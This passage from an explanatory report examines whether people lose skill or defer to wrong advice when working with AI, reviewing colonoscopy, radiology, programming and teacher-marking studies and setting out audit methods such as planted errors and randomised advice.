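*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) measures what doctors can do without AI. Deskilling is losing the ability to do a task unaided after relying on a machine for it. The study covered 19 endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen, and from then on the date determined whether it was switched on.

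Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after they adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

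They suggest that doctors who get used to the tool become less motivated and less focused without it. They also cite an experiment in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

The study's weakness is its lack of a comparison group. A detection rate depends on the patients as well as the doctor, and anything else that changed that winter could have lowered it. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that this increase in workload might explain the result. Patients from a waiting list may also have had fewer adenomas.

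The colonoscopies done with AI in the second period make the evidence for deskilling harder to interpret. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of them, a lower rate than they had found without AI a few months earlier, although the difference was not significant after adjustment. Randomised trials usually show that such tools raise the detection rate. If the tool was helping and the rate still fell, then either the doctors had become worse even when using it, or the patients or working conditions had changed.

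Rates fell most at the two centres where they started highest, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period. The number of advanced adenomas (the growths most likely to become cancer) found per colonoscopy did not change. The doctors may have missed more small growths while still finding the dangerous ones, but the study was too small to settle this.

Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems, and in a later exchange of letters they described the study as "hypothesis-generating". In one of the letters, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the result but argue that doctors may be moving their attention from spotting growths to other parts of the job, such as checking that they have seen the whole bowel wall. They consider this shift dangerous only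 if nobody keeps up the skills needed when the tool fails or misleads. The critical review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI.

### What happened in Norway after the AI was removed

A larger Norwegian trial followed in June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The team tracked 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after it was taken away. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

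| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors' rate fell by about three points when they lost the tool. They had lost some of the tool's help, but they were still no worse than when they started, so this isn't deskilling. A manager who compared only the last two columns would wrongly conclude that it was. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate had changed significantly between the first phase and the last.

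The trial doesn't refute the Polish result. Pedersen and colleagues point out that when Budzyń and colleagues measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Doctors' attention might drop while they are using the tool and recover after they stop. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from their tool, so they may never have relied on it.

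The trial could also have missed a modest loss. Researchers usually aim for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change of a given size. Detecting a five-point change from 30 per cent with that probability takes about 1,370 colonoscopies per phase. The experienced group did just over 1,000 per phase, and the inexperienced group did fewer than 700 in any phase. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. A lasting loss as large as the Polish average is therefore unlikely for them, but a smaller one is possible.

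By the last phase, the inexperienced doctors had been in the study for about two years on average, so ordinary practice could have improved their skills while the AI eroded them. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same concern about a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline after their hospital adopted AI. None of these colonoscopy studies randomly assigned some doctors to use AI for months and others to work without it, which would have separated the effect of AI from the effect of time.

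In the exchange of letters about their study, Budzyń and colleagues compared their result with research on pilots whose manual skills had declined after too much automation. Aviation has a longer record of automation, but flying by hand is partly a physical skill, so the comparison is looser for reviewers who only read scans or files.

### Skills that people never learn

The Polish endoscopists had an average of almost 28 years' experience, but a new doctor who has always worked with AI has no earlier level to fall from. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which is about medical training, uses the word deskilling only for the decline of a skill that someone once had. It argues that this decline is relatively easy to detect, because the person's results get worse, and in principle easy to treat by bringing back the lost practice. To find out whether newer staff never learned the skill, an organisation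 would have to compare them with people who trained without AI.

Learning is easier to study with a randomised experiment, because it can happen within an hour. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with a Python code library that none of them had used. They randomly chose half of the programmers to have an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz on the library, without AI. The programmers who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average, and they had not completed the tasks significantly faster.

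The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which Shen and Tamkin believe is how they learned. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, said the result matters because people will need such skills to oversee AI in high-stakes work.

How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Programmers who let it write or repair most of their code averaged less than 40 per cent on the quiz. Those who asked it to explain concepts, or asked follow-up questions about the code it had written, averaged 65 per cent or more. But the programmers chose these approaches themselves, and the curious or able ones may have asked better questions. The randomised comparison shows that access to the assistant reduced learning, but not that telling people to ask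 for explanations would restore it.

The programmers took the quiz right after the tasks, so the experiment can't show whether they would have caught up within a month. The quiz also tested a skill they had not yet acquired, so the result is not evidence that experienced reviewers lose skills they already have.

Other studies have followed people after they lost access to AI. Shen and Tamkin cite one by Wu and colleagues, in which AI improved people's work on tasks such as writing a performance review, but the improvement disappeared when they did later tasks alone. Wiles and colleagues found that consultants without a technical background could do more data science with AI, but not after it was taken away. Losing the tool's help in this way is different from losing a skill they had before. Bastani and colleagues (2025) warn of harm to students in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm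 Learning*.

However, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later did better without it than those who had trained conventionally. The study used existing records and included only six endoscopists, so differences between individuals could easily account for the result. Still, a tool that points at polyps plausibly teaches beginners what polyps look like, while one that writes a whole program leaves them less to do.

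### Overseers of AI agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the worry to AI agents, systems that carry out long, multi-step tasks with little human involvement. They sum up their argument as "oversight degrades the overseer". As an agent repeatedly asks for approval, its user gradually stops reading the requests closely. The user also does less of the underlying work, and so practices the skills needed to judge it less. Beginners may never acquire those skills.

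They add that the problem could reinforce itself. Companies often use people's approvals to train and evaluate their AI systems. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will favour such output, which is harder to review critically.

In this position paper, Mitchell and colleagues did not test their argument on overseers of agents. They rely on studies of other tasks, including some of the uncertain evidence on deskilling, and on programmers' own accounts of losing touch with their code. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that judging a search result is much easier than following an agent's plan while it runs, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. The first point persuasively explains why overseeing agents is difficult. Researchers could also measure whether overseers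 of agents lose skill over time, but hardly anyone has.

### How many cases it takes to notice a loss

Suppose that a team of reviewers gets 80 per cent of cases right without AI, and that after two years of using it the figure has dropped to 75 per cent. The team now makes a quarter more mistakes when working alone. To detect this drop, an auditor could score a sample of unaided decisions from each period. The number of cases needed in each sample is approximately

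n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracy rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives 80 per cent power. With rates of 0.80 and 0.75, the square brackets come to 0.3475 and the last term to 0.0025, so n is about 1,090 cases in each period.

| Fall in unaided accuracy | Cases needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 80% to 78% | about 6,500 |
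| 80% to 75% | about 1,090 |
| 80% to 70% | about 290 |
| 80% to 60% | about 80 |

Spot checks are usually much smaller. With 50 cases in each period, the auditor has only about a 9 per cent chance of detecting the five-point drop, and with 200 cases about 22 per cent. Checks this small can reveal a collapse in skill but will usually miss a slow decline, so a report of "no significant decline" in 50 cases gives almost no reassurance.

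If the auditor is measuring how many cancers the reviewers find, only patients with cancer count towards the 1,090. At an invented rate of five cancers per 1,000 women screened, the auditor would need the results of about 218,000 screenings in each period. This is why reader studies use sets with a much higher proportion of cancers than a clinic would see.

An auditor can reduce the number of cases needed by giving reviewers the same cases in both periods, so that differences between cases no longer add noise. If 10 per cent of the answers change from right to wrong and 5 per cent from wrong to right, about 470 cases are enough to detect the five-point drop. Reviewers are also unlikely to remember a mammogram after two years. Pooling reviewers helps too, since 20 people can produce 1,100 answers by judging 55 cases each. But the pooled result describes the team, and the average could hide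 one person's serious decline.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for indirect signs, such as reviewers spending less time on each case while approving just as many, or disagreeing with the AI less often over time. Software can easily collect these figures from every case. However, reviewers may also get faster as they gain experience, and disagree less because the AI has improved. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start changing how they work to improve their figures. An auditor can use the figures to decide where to look, but finding out whether reviewers have lost a skill requires scoring their unaided answers or, for the ability to notice bad advice, planting errors.

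All of this depends on a baseline, which an organisation can get by measuring what its reviewers do before it introduces an AI tool. Once everyone has used the tool for a year, the organisation can only compare its staff with people elsewhere.

### Working without the AI on purpose

The most common proposal is to have reviewers do some of their work unaided, much as Bainbridge suggested short periods of manual control for plant operators. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling practice with the AI switched off, in routine work or in simulation, and recording separately how well doctors perform with and without it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular unaided exercises and rotating people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. They also propose enforced breaks, though these address tiredness more than lost skill.

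*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) focuses more on junior staff. It proposes software that tracks what each person can do and gives them tasks slightly beyond it, with AI help that decreases as they improve. It presents this as better than having people watch an AI do the work.

None of these papers tests its proposal. The colonoscopy studies provide some indirect evidence, which is less encouraging than the proposals. The Polish centres switched their AI off on some days, so in the second period the doctors did 648 of their 1,382 colonoscopies, nearly half, without it. That is far more unaided work than most organisations would schedule. If the fall in detection was a real loss of skill, this much unaided work did not prevent it, and if it wasn't, the study doesn't show whether unaided practice preserves skill. In Norway, doctors who had stopped using AI altogether did about as well as they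 had before they started using it, which could mean that practice restored their skill or that they had never lost any.

An employer could test scheduled practice by randomly assigning some reviewers to one day a week without AI and the rest to none, then giving everyone the same unaided test after a year. Budzyń and colleagues have called for randomised trials on deskilling, but no result of this kind has yet been published for reviewers.

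Practising without AI can also harm patients when the cases are real. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 39.5 per cent of colonoscopies with AI and 31.9 per cent without it. If the tool accounts for the whole difference, they missed such polyps in seven or eight more patients per 100 when they worked without it. The experienced doctors did no better with the tool, so practising without it would not have caused them to miss more polyps.

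Where mistakes made without the AI could do serious harm, reviewers can practise on closed cases whose right answers are already known. This affects no patient or applicant, and it gives auditors the measurements they need. If 20 reviewers each judged five closed cases a month, they would produce 1,090 scored answers in about eleven months. Although this is slow, an auditor would then have a good chance of detecting a five-point loss in accuracy in the following year's results.

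## Planting wrong advice to see whether reviewers catch it

Anna, the skilled radiologist who follows any advice, would pass any test of unaided skill. To find out whether her skill protects patients while the tool is on, an auditor has to show her some deliberately wrong recommendations, called planted errors, and count how many she rejects. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that a reviewer rejects.

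A catch rate of 45 per cent could mean that the advice misled the reviewer in many cases, or that the cases were too hard for the reviewer anyway. To find out which, the auditor compares the catch rate with the reviewer's unaided accuracy on the same cases:

1. Reviewers judge a set of cases without the AI. The auditor already knows the right answers.
2. Some weeks later, they judge the same cases with a recommendation attached to each. They know that the AI can make mistakes, but not which recommendations are wrong.
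3. For the cases with wrong recommendations, the auditor subtracts the share that reviewers got right with the advice from the share they got right without it.

As in other reader studies, half the reviewers should do the two rounds in the opposite order. Most of the recommendations should be correct, and the auditor should also score the reviewers' answers to the correct ones.

Suppose that a reviewer sees wrong recommendations in 100 yes-or-no cases. Unaided, the reviewer recognises the right answer in 70 of them, but with the wrong advice on the screen, in only 45. The loss is 25 percentage points. Chance affects both figures, and the 95 per cent margin of error is

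1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 100 + 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.13

so the true loss is probably between 12 and 38 points. This formula treats the two rounds as separate samples. Comparing the two answers to each case narrows the range: if 30 answers went from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right, the margin falls to about 11 points.

The loss measures how much the advice suppresses ability that the reviewers have. Suppose the AI wrongly advises the four invented radiologists to send their patient home. Anna and David would both have recalled her without the advice, but only David does so with it. Bruno and Carla would have missed the cancer anyway. The number of correct decisions falls from two to one, so the loss is one in four. If all four would have missed the cancer with or without the advice, the loss would be zero, so the auditor has to report the catch rate and the unaided accuracy as well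 as the loss.

### Radiologists and false AI findings

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for breast images. The radiologists believed an AI had suggested a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

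| Radiologists | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, which published the study.

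These drops aren't losses in the sense of the worked example, because the two columns describe different mammograms, both read with advice, and there are no unaided readings to compare them with. Suppose the inexperienced radiologists would have got half of the 12 mammograms right alone. The wrong advice would then have lowered their accuracy on those mammograms by 30 points, and the other 30 points of the drop would come from the help that correct advice gave them elsewhere, or from differences in difficulty. The right-hand column may also understate how often radiologists caught the wrong advice, because BI-RADS has several categories and a radiologist can reject the AI's wrong category but choose another wrong one.

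Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham came much closer to the ideal design in a pilot study described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026). Ten readers judged mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial tool. The team used the tool's real errors instead of inventing them. The 60 cases included 14 cancers the tool had missed and 14 healthy women whose images it had wrongly marked. On the missed cancers, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 per cent unaided to 39 per cent with the tool.

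Eye tracking showed that readers fixated on the missed cancers slightly less often with the tool on, at 0.44 fixations per second compared with 0.47. This small change seems unlikely to explain the whole drop. Some readers may have looked at the cancers and dismissed them.

Of the healthy women with false marks, the readers correctly cleared 39 per cent with the tool, up from 21 per cent without it. The tool showed a suspicion score with each mark, and a low score may have reassured the readers. However, both results would also appear if the readers had become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round. The study can't rule this out because every reader did the unaided round first. A control group that read the images twice without AI would have helped.

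False alarms had the opposite effect in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), in which nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) that wasn't there, the inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. The count fell from 18 to 14 for the moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for the very experienced ones. Experience may have protected these readers completely, whereas it only partly protected the radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues. However, each group's 30 readings came from only a few people.

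### Whether explanations or training help

In a 2023 study of 457 hospital clinicians in the United States, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues measured a baseline of how accurate the clinicians were without AI. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing failure. They first read two written cases without AI, then six with AI predictions, three of which came from a deliberately biased model, as Physician's Weekly describes. The biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from the baseline, while the standard model's predictions, shown with explanations, raised it by 4.4 points, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). Two cases are far too few to measure one clinician's ability, but the average across 457 clinicians is informative.

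Jabbour told The Hospitalist that regulatory guidance had suggested explanations could reduce the harm from biased AI, though nobody had established that they did. Some clinicians therefore saw which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used. The physician Azra Bihorac notes in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (2026) that this did little to recover the lost accuracy.

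This is only weak evidence about the FDA's exemption for software that lets clinicians review the basis for its recommendations. A highlighted patch of an X-ray shows which area influenced the model's diagnosis of heart failure, but not why, and Jabbour and colleagues didn't test the fuller explanations that the FDA recommends.

An explanation may also help some reviewers more than others. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026), an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a study in which medical students deferred to wrong AI advice more than experienced doctors did. Xu, one of the researchers, suggests that experts check an explanation against what they already know, while beginners can treat it as part of the evidence.

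Training in AI didn't make doctors immune to wrong advice either. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan for a trial published in NEJM AI in 2026, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

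Bihorac describes one of the planted errors. A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing, weakness that worsened during the day, and antibodies that pointed to myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease of the nerves and muscles. The altered recommendation suggested ALS, a fatal one, and cited an electrical test of her muscles that was not in the information given to the physicians.

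Physicians offered the flawed recommendations scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages cover all six cases, including three with sound recommendations. If the errors didn't affect scores on those three, the unadjusted difference of 11.6 points implies a difference of about 23 points on the flawed ones. Only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the errors was probably larger.

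But nobody in the trial worked without AI, so the trial can't show how much the flawed recommendations suppressed the physicians' own ability. Physicians given flawed recommendations did worse than those given good ones, which would have happened even if they had ignored every error, because they had less help. The trial also can't show whether the course helped, since everyone had taken it.

A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), again planted errors in three of six recommendations. Half of its 72 physicians had a warning system that showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other AI models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than those without the warnings (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

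The lights are also AI advice, so a physician who rejects a recommendation because the light is red may still be following a machine. That could be good for patients, but it isn't evidence of independent judgement. The lights may also work better on planted errors than on real ones, because other models can easily detect a mistake that a researcher wrote into the text but may share the mistakes that ChatGPT makes by itself.

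### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

A reviewer who can't tell at first that the AI is wrong might learn it from the results. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as having high sensitivity to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. After each decision, the physician saw whether the patient recovered.

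The patients' labels had no bearing on whether they recovered. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70 per cent of treated patients and 20 per cent of untreated patients recovered. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70 per cent recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each type of patient.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled lowly sensitive | Correct rating |
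|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share treated | 89.3% | 55.7% | |
| Effective drug: rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78.3% | 36.8% | |
| Useless drug: rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' behaviour made the labels look accurate. They gave the effective drug less often to patients labelled as having low sensitivity, so about 17 fewer in every 100 of them would have recovered. A physician who looked only at how many patients with each label recovered would have concluded that the AI was right. The correct comparison was between treated patients with different labels.

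Even that comparison gave fairly weak evidence. The average physician treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. With groups this small, chance could easily make the recovery rates differ by 15 points, so it wasn't unreasonable to keep some faith in the labels. The physicians' ratings in the second experiment are harder to excuse. The average physician left about 19 of the 30 patients labelled "lowly sensitive" untreated and saw about 13 of them recover anyway, yet the average rating of the useless drug for such patients was 47.

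The AI caused only part of that mistake, because people tend to overrate useless treatments when recovery is common. The AI's part is the difference of about 20 points between the ratings for the two labels. That difference is evidence that the AI influenced people's judgment, but it is weaker evidence that the AI suppressed their ability, because Vinas and colleagues had no group that worked without labels.

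The researchers recruited the physicians online and relied on their word that they were doctors. They also acknowledge that deferring to a classification can be sensible when the disease and drug are unfamiliar, and they hadn't said whether anyone had validated the AI. But a hospital shouldn't expect its doctors to discover a faulty classification from their own patients. It can instead pool outcomes from many doctors' patients and compare treated patients who were given different labels.

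In the first experiment, physicians who rated the AI as more reliable didn't follow its labels significantly more than others did. Asking staff how much they trust a tool is therefore a poor substitute for testing what they do when it is wrong.

### The same wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

People may follow bad advice from anyone, so Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, changed only the supposed source of the advice. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers saw a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. Some believed the suggestion came from a colleague and others believed it came from an AI. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so the teachers could work out that the student deserved 8 when the suggested mark was too harsh, or 2 when it was too lenient.

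Teachers deferred more to the AI than to a colleague only when the suggested mark was too strict. In the harsh version, the teachers' own marks were on average 1.38 points from the deserved mark when the 5 supposedly came from a colleague, and 1.58 points when it supposedly came from an AI. After adjustment, the AI label added 0.30 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22 per cent. In the lenient version, the distances were 1.93 points for a colleague and 1.81 for an AI, which is not a significant difference.

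Most of the teachers' error had nothing to do with AI. A teacher who left the suggested 5 unchanged would have been 3 points from the right mark, and even when the suggestion came from a colleague, the average teacher was almost halfway between the right mark and the wrong one. But no group marked the exercise without a suggestion, so part of the error may come from how the teachers usually mark. Several commented that they take illness or family circumstances into account, which could explain generous marks for a weak exercise.

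Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers accepted the harsh AI marks because they considered the AI competent. Their evidence is less convincing, because they report that teachers in both versions rated the AI as less able than a colleague.

Their main result is still a good reason to plant errors in both directions. An auditor who tested the teachers only with generous marks would have concluded that the AI label made no difference. Tests of mammogram readers also need both kinds of error, because a reader may dismiss false alarms but rely on the software when it flags nothing.

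### False threats in real luggage

Airports have planted false targets in live work for many years. Threat image projection software inserts a stored image of a bomb or other prohibited item into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag and records whether the security officer reports it. The thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* says airports typically measure detection this way. The idea is older than airport screening; Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and factory inspectors.

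The officers don't see a recommendation, so the method tests their attention and skill rather than their resistance to bad advice. It is still the best example of what planted tests can achieve at scale. Researchers analysed about 1.2 million inserted images shown to 728 officers at one European airport over four years. About 100 images per officer gave a fairly reliable measure of individual performance, provided the images weren't too easy. The results also predicted officers' performance in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. The experiments by Dratsch, Jabbour and Qazi had no comparable check against errors in real work.

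Inserted images also change the performance they are used to measure. Real bombs are so rare that most officers never see one, and people are worse at detecting things that seldom appear. The software shows officers threats more often and gives them feedback, which may keep them more attentive. The measured detection rate therefore describes officers who expect tests and might not apply at an airport that switched the software off.

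Because the tests run all day, they can also show when performance declines. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, describes a study in which officers with a high workload started to miss more inserted items after ten minutes. The detection rate first fell by 2 per cent and then declined faster as the shift went on. EU rules limit each session at the screen to 20 minutes. Someone who approves AI recommendations for hours at a time may also start to miss more errors, and an auditor could check for this by spreading planted errors across the working day.

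### Errors that are too obvious or too common

Some inserted images look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that this could undermine the method. An officer who notices the editing rather than the bomb gets credit for a detection, but noticing editing won't help them find a real bomb. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005) recommends using a large library of threats that represent the items officers need to find, and adjusting for how difficult each one is to see, which can depend on its angle or the clutter around it.

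Planted AI errors need the same care. Goulas and colleagues checked their wrong marks against mistakes ChatGPT made when it graded the exercises. Using a tool's own past mistakes, as Chen's team did, is simpler and more realistic, but a new tool may not have made enough mistakes yet.

The choice of cases matters as much as the wording of the error. An AI's real mistakes may be concentrated in difficult cases. If an auditor picks cases at random and reverses the recommendations, many of the errors will be in easy cases that the AI would never get wrong, and reviewers will catch a larger share of them than of the AI's real mistakes. But very hard cases are uninformative too. If reviewers recognise only 10 of 100 right answers unaided, wrong advice can lower their score by at most 10 points, however readily they follow it.

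Frequent errors can teach reviewers to be suspicious. Dratsch and colleagues gave their radiologists wrong recommendations in 30 per cent of the later cases. For Jabbour's clinicians, the advice was wrong in half of the cases that came with AI advice, and the rate was the same for those of Qazi's physicians who received flawed advice. A tool in everyday use may be wrong in one case in 20, or far fewer. Reviewers who rarely see a mistake have less reason to look for one, so catch rates in practice could be lower than in these experiments. On the other hand, as in any reader study, participants may have taken less care than they would with real patients.

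A realistic error rate makes the test much larger. At one error in 20, an auditor needs 2,000 judgements to include 100 planted errors. Twenty reviewers could each judge 100 cases, but each would see only five errors, so the test could assess the team but not any one member. An auditor could also raise the error rate gradually to see when reviewers notice. Bihorac mentions a trial with recorded heart sounds in which the AI similarly became less reliable.

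Warning reviewers about a flaw in AI advice doesn't necessarily make them reject the advice. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) asked 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants. They gave some participants an AI that strongly favoured men and warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. These participants followed it as often as others followed an AI that ignored gender and nationality. However, participants earned more if they chose applicants who performed well, and the biased AI predicted performance somewhat better, so they had a financial reason to follow it.

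### Planting errors in live cases

If an airport security officer misses a fake bomb added to the scan of a harmless bag, no one is hurt. But if an auditor changes the recommendation for a real patient from "recall" to "no recall" and the radiologist accepts it, a woman with cancer may go home untreated. This is why AESIA would limit deliberate errors to test environments.

Live cases also have a practical drawback, because the auditor usually doesn't know the right answer yet. Reversing a recommendation makes it wrong only if the AI was right. If the AI was mistaken, the reversal corrects the recommendation, and the auditor would wrongly count a radiologist who accepted it as having missed an error.

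The closest equivalent to the airport method is to add a complete test case to the ordinary queue. The radiologist would see a past patient's mammogram, for which the diagnosis is known, with a wrong recommendation attached. The software would record the radiologist's answer without using it in anyone's care. A missed error would then harm nobody, but test cases take time away from real ones. This works less well where reviewers can recognise an old case or need to speak to the person concerned, as in many benefit claims. An organisation could instead plant errors in live cases and have a second person correct the decisions before they take effect, but any failure of that safeguard would harm someone who never agreed to take part.

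Reviewers should know that such tests happen, even if they don't know when. An employer who keeps the tests secret risks losing reviewers' trust once they find out, and the method remains useful with airport officers who know they are tested. Reviewers also have good reason to ask how the results will be used. With ten planted errors and a catch rate of 45 per cent, the margin of error is about 31 points either way, so a manager who disciplined someone over that result would mostly be punishing bad luck. Reviewers who feared discipline might start rejecting correct recommendations to be safe.

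Airport officers are told how they did, and radiologists could probably also learn from seeing the cancers they missed. But immediate feedback shows reviewers how often the planted errors occur and makes them more alert for the rest of the round. An auditor who wants to measure reviewers' usual performance therefore has to withhold feedback until the round ends.

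## Randomising the advice where there is no right answer

Planted errors can't test how reviewers handle judgement calls, where competent people could defend more than one answer. For example, an economist evaluating a farm subsidy can reasonably measure the harvest per hectare or per dollar spent. If the AI suggests one of these and the economist agrees, there is no error to catch, so we can't calculate a catch rate or call the economist over-reliant.

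Decisions with no right answer make up a growing part of expert work as AI takes over coding and calculations. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an AI agent still decide what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. The influence test can check this assumption where a reviewer who only looks for errors can't, because comparing decisions made under opposite advice doesn't require knowing which option is better.

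### The flip rate

Suppose that a decision has two defensible options, A and B, and that a coin flip determines which one the AI favours. The flip rate is the difference in how often reviewers choose an option when the AI favours it and when the AI favours the alternative:

flip rate = P(reviewer chooses A, if the AI favours A) − P(reviewer chooses A, if the AI favours B)

Because a coin toss determines the advice, any difference beyond chance is the effect of the advice. The flip rate is zero if the advice makes no difference and 100 percentage points if everyone follows it.

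With a fair coin, the flip rate can also be calculated from how often reviewers agree with the AI. Half of the time the AI favours A, and half of the time B, so

agreement = ½ × P(chooses A, if the AI favours A) + ½ × P(chooses B, if the AI favours B)

The last probability is one minus P(chooses A, if the AI favours B), which gives

agreement = ½ × (1 + flip rate), or flip rate = 2 × agreement − 1

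Agreement of 86 per cent therefore means a flip rate of 72 points. Out of 100 decisions, 72 follow the coin. The other 28 would have been the same whatever the AI recommended, but the coin matches half of them by chance, and these 14 bring agreement to 86. If a few reviewers defied the AI on principle, more than 72 decisions must have followed it to produce the same total.

Agreement reveals influence here only because the coin is fair. Suppose that an AI in everyday use recommends A in 86 per cent of cases, and a reviewer always chooses A out of habit. They also agree 86 per cent of the time, but the flip rate is zero. High agreement in a log is therefore weak evidence of influence, for the same reason that a high rate of refusals after poor credit scores was.

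Estimating the flip rate takes a fair number of decisions. With 100 decisions under each recommendation, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 14 points if the true rate is near zero and about 10 if it is near 72. With ten under each, which is more than many reviewers would make in a short test, the margin is about 30 points if the true rate is near 72.

Randomising the advice does less obvious harm in live work than planting errors, because nobody receives a recommendation that an expert would call wrong. But someone can still lose a benefit or a job through a defensible decision, and that person might reasonably object that randomised advice influenced it.

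### Fifty analysts and a farming cooperative

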